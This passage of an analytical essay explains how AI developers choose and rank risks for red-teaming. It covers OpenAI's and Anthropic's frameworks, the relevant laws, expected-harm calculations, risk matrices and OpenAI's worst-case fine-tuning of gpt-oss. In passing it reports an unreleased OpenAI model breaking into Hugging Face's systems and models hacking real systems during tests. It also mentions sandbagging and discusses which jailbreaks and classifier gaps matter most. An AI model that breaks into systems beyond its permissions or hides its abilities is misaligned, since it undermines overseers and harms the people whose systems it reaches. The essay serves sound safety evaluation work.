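OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is a clearer example of how the "measurable" criterion can keep a severe danger off the tracked list. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list in 2025, partly because it can't fully study weapons development without access to classified information. It also noted that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment, which AI can't supply. OpenAI still tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, but it lacks a good way to measure how much a model could help if it didn't refuse.

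The obvious objection to this criterion is that a harm can be serious even if nobody can test for it. It can also be self-fulfilling, because nobody builds a test for a harm that was left off the list for lacking one.

The best reason to leave a harm out until the team has agreed how it would act on the results is that testing is supposed to inform decisions. Suppose a team has 400 expert hours and spends 100 on each of four categories. Adding a fifth and splitting the time equally leaves 80 hours for each. If nobody has agreed what result in the new category would delay a release or strengthen a safeguard, the team has taken 20 hours from each of the others to produce transcripts it can't interpret. OpenAI applied similar reasoning when it deleted the "low" and "medium" risk levels from its framework, because they played no part in how it ran the process.

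This is a good argument about the weeks before a release, when expert time is scarce, but it doesn't justify a company spending nothing on building the missing test during the rest of the year.

OpenAI uses its Research Categories to address that problem. It commits to developing threat models for them, improving the science of measurement, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results of periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the framework. Some of the categories also affect current testing. If a model might be sandbagging, for instance, OpenAI plans to use elicitation that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 includes an update on sandbagging, so the list has led to at least some public reporting.

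But a Research Category is a much weaker commitment than a tracked one, with no deadline for producing a test and no general requirement to measure these abilities in every release. The first version of the framework tracked "model autonomy" as a whole. The second kept self-improvement on the tracked list but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to research. They were still Research Categories when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

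*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, praises the framework for covering misalignment during a model's use inside the company, which the earlier version barely covered. The post also argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs.

The objection is therefore weaker for nuclear weapons, which are on the research list, because OpenAI at least has a stated duty to keep researching that risk. The objection still fully applies to persuasion, which isn't on either list.

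For novel weapons, Anthropic avoids some of these problems by keeping the threat on the main list and admitting that its evidence is weak. But outsiders may find it harder to tell what result would change the company's mind. Still, if the worst outcome is a pandemic, running a poor test now seems better than waiting for a good one, as long as everyone treats the test as poor.

### What the law adds

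Developers no longer have complete freedom to choose their categories. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Companies that sign also have to look for other systemic risks that their models might create.

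California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

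OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to meet these obligations, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. The new document covers the same four areas as the EU Code, so it adds manipulation and groups nuclear weapons with biological ones, though OpenAI's threat models for nuclear risks are still at the research stage.

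The legal definition also has a much lower bar for severity. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals, killed 80 people and destroyed $2 billion worth of property would meet the legal definition but fall far short of OpenAI's.

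However, a legal category doesn't automatically give testers a level of capability to test for. The law has put manipulation back on an OpenAI list, but OpenAI has set no capability tiers for it. It has set tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. Its position in 2025 was similar.

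Anthropic also separates its own priorities from its legal duties. In its policy, "catastrophic risk" means the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with the narrower definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. The four threat models therefore show what worries Anthropic most, but they don't cover everything the law requires it to assess.

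According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks in turn provided a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This may help explain why the legal categories look so much like the ones companies had already chosen. Lawmakers may therefore also have missed some of the harms that the companies overlooked.

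## What happens when risks are ranked by severity times likelihood?

Once a framework has listed the harms eligible for testing, testers have to decide which to test first. The most familiar way is to rank the harms by expected harm, which is severity times likelihood, summed over the possible outcomes. If a kind of misuse has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people this year and a 10% chance of killing 50, its expected harm is 10 + 5, or 15 deaths this year.

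Risk managers in other fields already work this way. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then put effort into reducing each one in proportion to its expected harm.

The best argument for the method is that it gives unlike harms a common unit. A team choosing between investment scams and nerve agents can't compare them directly, but it can compare its estimates of the yearly losses from each. It also forces people to state their assumptions. If one specialist calls a risk "serious" and another calls it "moderate", they may not know whether they disagree. Suppose the first means a one-in-1,000 chance of 20 deaths, and the second means a one-in-100,000 chance of 2,000. Both come to 0.02 expected deaths, so the specialists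 would give the risk the same rank even though they disagree about both its likelihood and its severity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they differ. They add that nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment because of benefits like this.

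Teams still have to decide whose harm counts when they rate severity. Sinha and colleagues want red teams to estimate "business or mission value," which suits a bank testing its own chatbot. But a developer that ranked risks by its own losses might put the theft of its training data above injuries to strangers.

### Two harms that change places

The probabilities of the harms that worry AI developers most are usually unknown, so ranking risks by severity times likelihood can depend on how the team handles its uncertainty.

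Take two invented harms. Harm A would kill a million people, and experts put its annual probability between one in a million and one in 10,000. They think each tenfold step in that range is equally likely (a uniform distribution on a log scale), so there are even odds that the true figure is above one in 100,000. Harm B is almost certain to kill 20 people a year.

The central estimate for A is one in 100,000, which gives 10 expected deaths a year. That puts A well below B.

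Using the average instead puts A above B. A's expected harm averages 3.9 deaths a year if the true probability is in the lower half of the range and 39.1 if it is in the upper half. The two halves are equally likely, so the overall average is 21.5. The general formula for the average probability is (b − a) / ln(b / a), where a and b are the lower and upper ends of the range. Here that is 0.000099 / 4.605, or about 0.0000215.

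Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. A's expected harm has only about a 35% chance of being greater than B's, so B is the right answer to which is probably larger. But a team ranking by expected harm should use the average, because the central estimate doesn't reflect how high the upper half of A's range goes, and that half accounts for about 91% of A's expected deaths.

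Unfortunately, the average depends heavily on the ends of the range, which are often the figures that experts have thought about least.

| Yearly probability of A | Central estimate (deaths a year) | Average (deaths a year) | Ranked first by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 21.5 | A |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 11,000 | 9.5 | 19.9 | B |
| 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 | 14.5 | B |
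| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 31.6 | 145 | A |

No expert could seriously defend one in 10,000 over one in 11,000 as the top of the range, yet that change is enough to put B first. A sensible team would call the original comparison a tie. It would be much more interested in the last row, where a tenfold mistake at the top makes A seven times as bad as B. (The higher-ranked harm needn't get more testing hours anyway, since testing may do little to reduce it.)

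Expected harm also treats one million deaths as exactly 50,000 times as bad as 20. Someone who thinks losing a million people at once would do extra damage, perhaps because a society might not recover, would have to add that damage to the severity figure or rank A higher for reasons outside the calculation.

### Boxes instead of numbers

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of estimating probabilities, because people find it much easier to agree that something is "unlikely" than that its probability is 0.3%. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, each divided into bands such as "rare" to "frequent" and "negligible" to "catastrophic". Each box has a rating, usually low, medium or high.

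In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that grids combining severity and likelihood can produce badly wrong rankings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, which applies a US military safety standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency. The ounce spills are rated negligible in severity, so that leak is ranked as a medium risk, while the other is ranked as high. But the medium-risk leak releases 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the high-risk one.

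Coarse bands cause this kind of error. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%, because so many different risks fall into the same box.

His most striking result is that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when more severe harms are rarer, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team uses a two-by-two grid and counts a likelihood above 50% or a severity above 50 deaths as high. A harm is rated high if both its likelihood and severity are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

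| Harm | Chance this year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 65% | 10 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Y | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| Z | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

Y has more than twice the expected harm of either X or Z, but it gets the lowest rating because it falls just under both cut-offs. A team that followed the ratings would test Y last. The matrix ranks Y wrongly against both X and Z, whereas a coin toss would get each comparison right half the time.

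The more severe AI harms are broadly the less likely ones. Chatbots constantly give wrong answers, most of which do little damage, while an AI-assisted pandemic would do enormous damage but hasn't happened. Cox acknowledged, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, that risk matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together, but he warned that the opposite "may be common in practice".

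A team could build a better matrix by making each severity and likelihood band ten times the size of the last, then adding the band numbers. This gets rankings right to within about an order of magnitude. Harms A and B would then score roughly the same, which is consistent with the evidence.

Even with a better grid, a team can't add risks together. If it splits phishing into ten narrower risks, each might be rated low even though phishing as a whole was rated high. If the team uses expected harm instead, the ten parts still add up to the original total, provided they don't overlap.

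### What companies publish about likelihood

AI companies reason in terms of expected harm but rarely publish the probabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic put the expected harm of sabotage at about half that of the catastrophes it makes more likely, but this figure applies only once the sabotage has taken place. If the chance of such sabotage were one in ten, its expected harm would be a twentieth of that of the catastrophes.

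Anthropic describes the chance of this sabotage only in words. It would consider it "very unlikely" if its models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what the models did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight. Both statements are reasonable, but neither gives a number that can be multiplied by severity.

The overall ratings are also given in words. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, the highest of the four ratings, even though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced teams develop them.

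Anthropic probably prioritised novel weapons because they could do far more damage than COVID-19. With that much harm at stake, even a small probability could easily make them the top risk by expected harm. But a company that looked only at the worst case would also prioritise them. Without even a rough range for the probability, outsiders can't tell which reasoning Anthropic used.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how common this is. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the initial scores on each criterion, and two others checked them for consistency.

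One criterion is "prioritization of severe and probable risks". To score well, a company should estimate the severity and probability of each of its threat models, publish the estimates, and concentrate on the threats with the highest product of the two.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | Cohere |
| 50% | Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 25% | Anthropic, Meta, Amazon |
| 10% | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, xAI |
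| 0% | Magic, Naver |

Cohere ranked first on this criterion but last in the overall assessment, with 8%, because the criterion makes up only 0.6% of the total score. Cohere earned its mark by rating the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, the two ratings that a risk matrix combines. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" together, though SaferAI found no clear link between that formula and particular threat scenarios.

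Both companies may have an easier job than the others. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, their frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophes, and ordinary failures leave records that a company can use to estimate how often they happen. Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI, saying that research on their likelihood is immature. This is a serious weakness in a ranking method, because a harm with an unknown probability ends up below one with a small probability, and Harm A would drop off the list.

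None of the 12 companies published severity and probability scores for its threat models. All of them scored 0% on stating a maximum acceptable risk, expressed as severity multiplied by probability. SaferAI's example of such a limit is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm in casualties and dollars, but it didn't say what probability of that harm it would tolerate.

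SaferAI assessed what companies had committed to in their frameworks, so a team with good private estimates could still score zero. It used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. Its researchers helped write the proposal behind the criteria, which helps explain why companies with a different approach scored badly. Despite these limitations, the low scores are good evidence that outsiders can't check how most companies rank their risks.

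### Asking 272 experts

Researchers outside the companies have tried to supply some of the missing numbers. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a multi-round survey in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for the period up to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

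The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

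A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one if organisations and governments took no new AI-specific precautions. Even with cost-effective precautions, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

These figures are alarming, but they don't help a red team much in ranking what to test. The top five risks are within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale. The first and third also overlap, since AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. A red team also can't measure the danger of competition between developers by attacking a model.

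Averaging the severity levels causes a subtler problem, similar to the one Cox found. Level 4, "severe" physical harm, covers up to a million deaths, and level 5, "catastrophic", covers anything above that. A risk certain to kill 1,000 people therefore scores 4, while a risk with equal chances of negligible harm and of more than a million deaths scores only 3, although its expected death toll is over 500,000. The column showing the chance of catastrophe is more useful for finding the largest expected harms.

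The thresholds for that column are a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which are comparable only if a death is pricedat $100,000. Governments in rich countries often value preventing a death at millions of dollars. Some of the 24 risks can reach $100 billion far more easily than a million deaths, which probably raises the percentages. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

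The experts' estimates may also be skewed upwards, because specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and those who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much larger catastrophe of around 800 million deaths. The experts also disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is the part of the estimate that matters most for expected harm.

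Scoring the risks produced different answers from asking people what worried them. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth out of 24 when all the experts picked their top three concerns, but twentieth in the severity ratings. Vivid examples may have influenced the quick choice and caused some of that gap, which is a reason to do the scoring. But different people answered the two questions, and some may have been worried about things the severity scale didn't capture.

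### Building the number from its parts

Murray and colleagues, a team led by SaferAI, took a more detailed approach. Instead of asking for the overall probability of a disaster, they split nine kinds of cyberattack into parts that experts could estimate separately. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by top state agencies. In each model, the expected yearly loss is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

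In a made-up example, 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 50%, the expected loss would be about $51 million, or five times as much. Errors multiply too, so an analyst who overestimated each factor by 50% would also get $51 million.

The team first estimated each factor for attackers who used little or no AI. They then estimated how it would change as AI systems solved harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts did this for one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each had to give about 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. Doing the same for all nine risk models would have taken thousands of estimates, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play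 five imaginary experts and asked a human specialist to look for implausible answers. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the general method.

The team then ran simulations, each time drawing every factor from the same expert. This matters because people who expect more attacks may also expect a larger share of them to succeed. Suppose one expert predicts 10 attempts with a 1% success rate and another predicts 100 attempts with a 10% rate. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average rate gives about three successful attacks. Calculating each expert's total first and then averaging the totals gives about five.

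In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time raised the expected loss, most of all for phishing. In the other two, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies, it appeared to reduce the loss. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which cut off the high end and lowered the average. Lowering the top of the range for harm A has the same effect, so the apparent drop may have little to do with attackers.

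The real and simulated experts could be compared directly on the small-business ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the factors were multiplied together, the human estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting estimate, apparently having ignored it.

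Murray and colleagues rightly recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their data was poor, because attackers publish very little and victims often don't disclose attacks. The results are also dated. The strongest real systems they considered solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench in late 2025. They also modelled an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the estimated losses were significantly higher. Now that OpenAI's Astra has reached Critical in cybersecurity, the higher estimates are probably the better guide.

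Comparisons within the models may be more useful to a red team than the totals. Across the nine models, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and causing the final damage. A team short of time could reasonably start with those stages, though the pattern varied a lot between kinds of attack. The models can also show which estimate contributes most to the uncertainty, and so where a new test would be most informative.

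Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate because analysts can start from thousands of past attacks, but they have no such record for loss of control over AI. The Independent quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wants companies to prove they can reduce the yearly risk to one in a hundred million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He complains that they admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers".

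If losing control of an AI would kill a million people, a yearly risk of one in ten means 100,000 expected deaths a year, 5,000 times as many as the 20 from harm B. If the yearly risk is one in a hundred million, it means 0.01 expected deaths a year, and harm B causes 2,000 times as many.

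## What does testing for the worst case change?

If experts can't agree whether a disaster has a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of happening, a team can test for the worst case instead of estimating the odds. The team assumes that a capable and persistent attacker will get hold of the model, or that the model will use its full abilities to do harm, and asks how bad the result could be.

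Testing for the worst case settles the order of the two hypothetical harms from the last section. Harm A could kill a million people and harm B kills 20 a year, so A comes first whether its yearly probability is one in 10,000 or one in a billion. So the team doesn't have to justify the higher estimate to put A first.

Testing for the worst case also changes how testers work. They use a version of the model without refusals or filters, and they put a lot of effort into elicitation. They want to know the most that anyone could get from the model, whereas an ordinary test shows roughly what an ordinary user would get.

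### Why a reassuring result covers more people

If a skilled team with the safeguards off can't get a workable plan out of a model, a less skilled person who also has to get past the safeguards almost certainly can't either. One good test that simulates the strongest attacker can therefore replace many that simulate weaker ones.

Anthropic used this reasoning in its February 2026 risk report. In an earlier trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%. With safeguards removed, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the score to 42% and the stronger Claude Opus 4 raised it to 63%, both with wide margins of error. Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that Sonnet 4 and its weaker models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them, so it gave them lighter protection. It didn't have to estimate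 how many attackers there were or how often they would get past a filter.

An alarming result doesn't apply in the same way to a model with its safeguards on. Participants in the Opus 4 test worked with the safeguards off, and even then they all made critical errors. Their score doesn't show whether someone facing Anthropic's classifiers could do as well.

The reasoning also works for what attackers can achieve, but not for uplift, which is how much the model improves their results. Suppose a specialist's plan scores 80 without a model and 82 with it, while a novice's goes from 20 to 50. A trial that recruited only specialists because they are the most dangerous would find an uplift of two points and miss the novice's uplift of 30.

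### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Worst-case testing matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. Developers also can't take these models back once they are released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

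Before releasing that model in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the released version, which an attacker can modify.

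The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate that attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They used OpenAI's best in-house training methods. They left out self-improvement, the framework's other tracked category, because the model wasn't close to the High level and extra training seemed unlikely to change that. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

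OpenAI compared the results with those of three leading open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High.

| Compared with | Biology, after the extra training | Hacking, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; similar on average on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | No better on any test |
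| Open-weight models | Generally the most capable; about 3–5 points above DeepSeek's model on SecureBio's tests | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline |

One biology test shows why refusal rates can mislead. The released model scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. But on laboratory protocols it stayed below the experts, even though the researchers had built training data to address that weakness.

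The hacking results were more reassuring. The training barely improved scores on professional-level challenges, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional set if it had 367 attempts at each challenge. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

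OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release decision. The first is whether attackers could train the model to a High capability level in either field. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers couldn't. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

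Wallace and colleagues didn't have the capacity to give the rival models the same extra training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which supports their conclusion that the release added little risk. But small increases can add up. If each new open-weight model scored three points above the last, no single release would look like a big step, yet ten of them would raise the score by 30 points. The researchers recognise this problem and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

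METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, but they can't tell how far either model was from High.

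METR also noted a gap in the threat model. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for honest reasons and release the result, which someone else could then misuse. The attacker's budget would be irrelevant because the start-up would already have paid for the costly retraining.

Since then, more publications have endorsed worst-case testing of open-weight models than have reported examples of it. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, argues that developers should treat these tests as a necessary step before release, because standard tests show only the minimum a determined attacker could achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls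 for them, but says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

The reassuring result from 2025 is also out of date. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to 12 months. OpenAI was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If those estimates are right, open-weight models should have caught up with it by the middle of 2026, so a developer repeating OpenAI's study today might well find a reason not to release its model.

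### The worst case depends on the threat model

OpenAI had to choose a budget for its attacker. For a closed model, testers also have to decide how much help an attacker needs, because the attacker has to keep getting past the safeguards while using the model.

Anthropic's February report, like its May 2025 report on safeguards, assumes that making a biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would need to ask dozens of questions over much of that time. Anthropic uses this assumption to decide which jailbreaks to prioritise. Someone who needs months of help needs a technique that works on one question after another, so Anthropic gives priority to universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain. The answers also have to stay accurate and detailed, so it gives priority to jailbreaks that preserve the model's ability. Techniques that work briefly or make the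 answers much worse get lower priority, and Anthropic's bug bounty pays less for jailbreaks that aren't universal.

A simplified calculation shows how much the length of the project matters. Suppose every answer has to be right and the attacker can't spot mistakes. Each answer has a 95% chance of being right with one jailbreak and an 80% chance with another.

| Answers needed | Chance that all are right at 95% each | Chance that all are right at 80% each |
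|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 36 | 16% | 0.03% |

The second jailbreak is almost useless for a project that needs 36 answers, but it's nearly as good as the first for someone who needs only one, so a red team that ignored it would be making a serious mistake.

Somebody might get a detailed plan in one session, then carry it out without any more help from the model. Anthropic says it can't take a confident view on this, but it expects people with months to spend to gain far more from continuing help. If Anthropic is wrong, its classifiers should still reduce the risk, because they are also designed to block brief requests and many jailbreaks seem to make the model less capable. But Anthropic says it would be less confident in that case.

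### What changed in August

Anthropic kept the assumption in its August 2026 report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also argued that a single exchange is unlikely to help much because its models have "poor strategic judgment". He objects that a group may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single answer could solve. His objection seems logically sound, since people who already have a strategy don't need one from the model.

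In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, and said its earlier report had failed to consider the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

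None of those people needed a jailbreak, because the classifiers weren't running. Red-teamers therefore couldn't have found this gap by attacking the classifiers. The February report had covered people with official exemptions, including up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, but the contractors outnumbered them five to one.

Anthropic used a model to search the conversations, and its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that its own teams' work and deliberate red-teaming didn't explain. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason depends on the assumption about long projects and would be weaker if one short conversation could help a lot.

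Anthropic's priorities are different for hacking. In 2026 it published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks on four things: how far they take attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. Breadth still counts, but Anthropic can raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough, such as one that reveals a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The last two ratings also account for likelihood, since attackers are more likely to use a technique that is public and easy.

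### Where the approach runs out

If an engineered pandemic and a loss of control over AI could each kill millions of people, comparing their worst cases doesn't show which to test first. More precise death tolls could make the ranking worse. Suppose harm C could kill two million people but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year. Ranking by worst-case death toll would put C ahead of harm A, although C's expected toll is 0.002 deaths a year and A's is about 21.5.

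Anthropic still considers likelihood when it has to choose between threats. It puts biological weapons ahead of chemical ones partly because a chemical campaign would probably need many smaller attacks to become catastrophic, which would give people chances to detect it. In August it published rough probabilities for novel weapons. Mowshowitz reports these as a 1–10% chance that a given group attempts to make one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying them gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. Anthropic treats one in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the overall risk and cites others as low as one in 20,000, which would fit about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, especially for accidental release. The range is very wide, but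 outsiders can dispute the figures, which they couldn't do with February's "highly unlikely".

The approach also favours disasters that people can imagine over harms that happen all the time. Harm B kills 20 people every year, but gets no testing until the team has ruled out every possible catastrophe, which it can never do. Someone can also connect almost any behaviour to a catastrophe with a long enough story. A chatbot's bad medical advice could, in principle, disable the one official who would have stopped a war. A team has to reject stories like that as implausible, so it's still judging likelihood, but without writing down a number.

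Testing for the worst case is also expensive. OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least $1 million for computing, enough for about 19 runs of ExploitBench at the earlier estimate of $52,000 each. The team also needs people who can train models well, experts who can judge the results, and secure facilities, since models hacked real systems during tests in 2026. But assuming the worst can save money later. Once Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, it required them for every model at least as capable. It then reserved expensive uplift trials for weaker models, where the results could still change the level of protection.

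Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that some harms leave no chance to learn from mistakes. Anthropic says it tries to prevent rare catastrophes because they give little early warning and are hard to respond to step by step. This argument is strong even for a team that ranks by expected harm. Suppose a developer would notice and fix harm B within a month of release. About 1.7 people would die before the fix, so testing beforehand could save at most 1.7 lives. Nobody can fix harm A afterwards, so testing beforehand could prevent all 21.5 of its expected deaths a year. The two harms were nearly tied in the original ranking, but A is now about 13 times as important to test for before release.

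That comparison still depends on the probability of A. If A's average chance were one in a million a year, testing could prevent only one expected death, and B would come first again. A team also can't use the argument to distinguish a pandemic from a permanent loss of control, because people couldn't undo either.

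## How do capability thresholds decide how deeply a model is tested?

Worst-case tests cost too much to run in full on every model, so a team uses capability thresholds to reserve them for models that might be dangerous. The team first runs a cheap check on each new model for signs that it is near a threshold, and pays for experts and long trials only if it finds them.

### From a cheap screen to a costly test

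At OpenAI, the process has four steps:

1. The company defines a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to give novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons.
2. Staff run automated tests on every model that the Preparedness Framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous level.
3. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can decide that the model has reached the level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluator.
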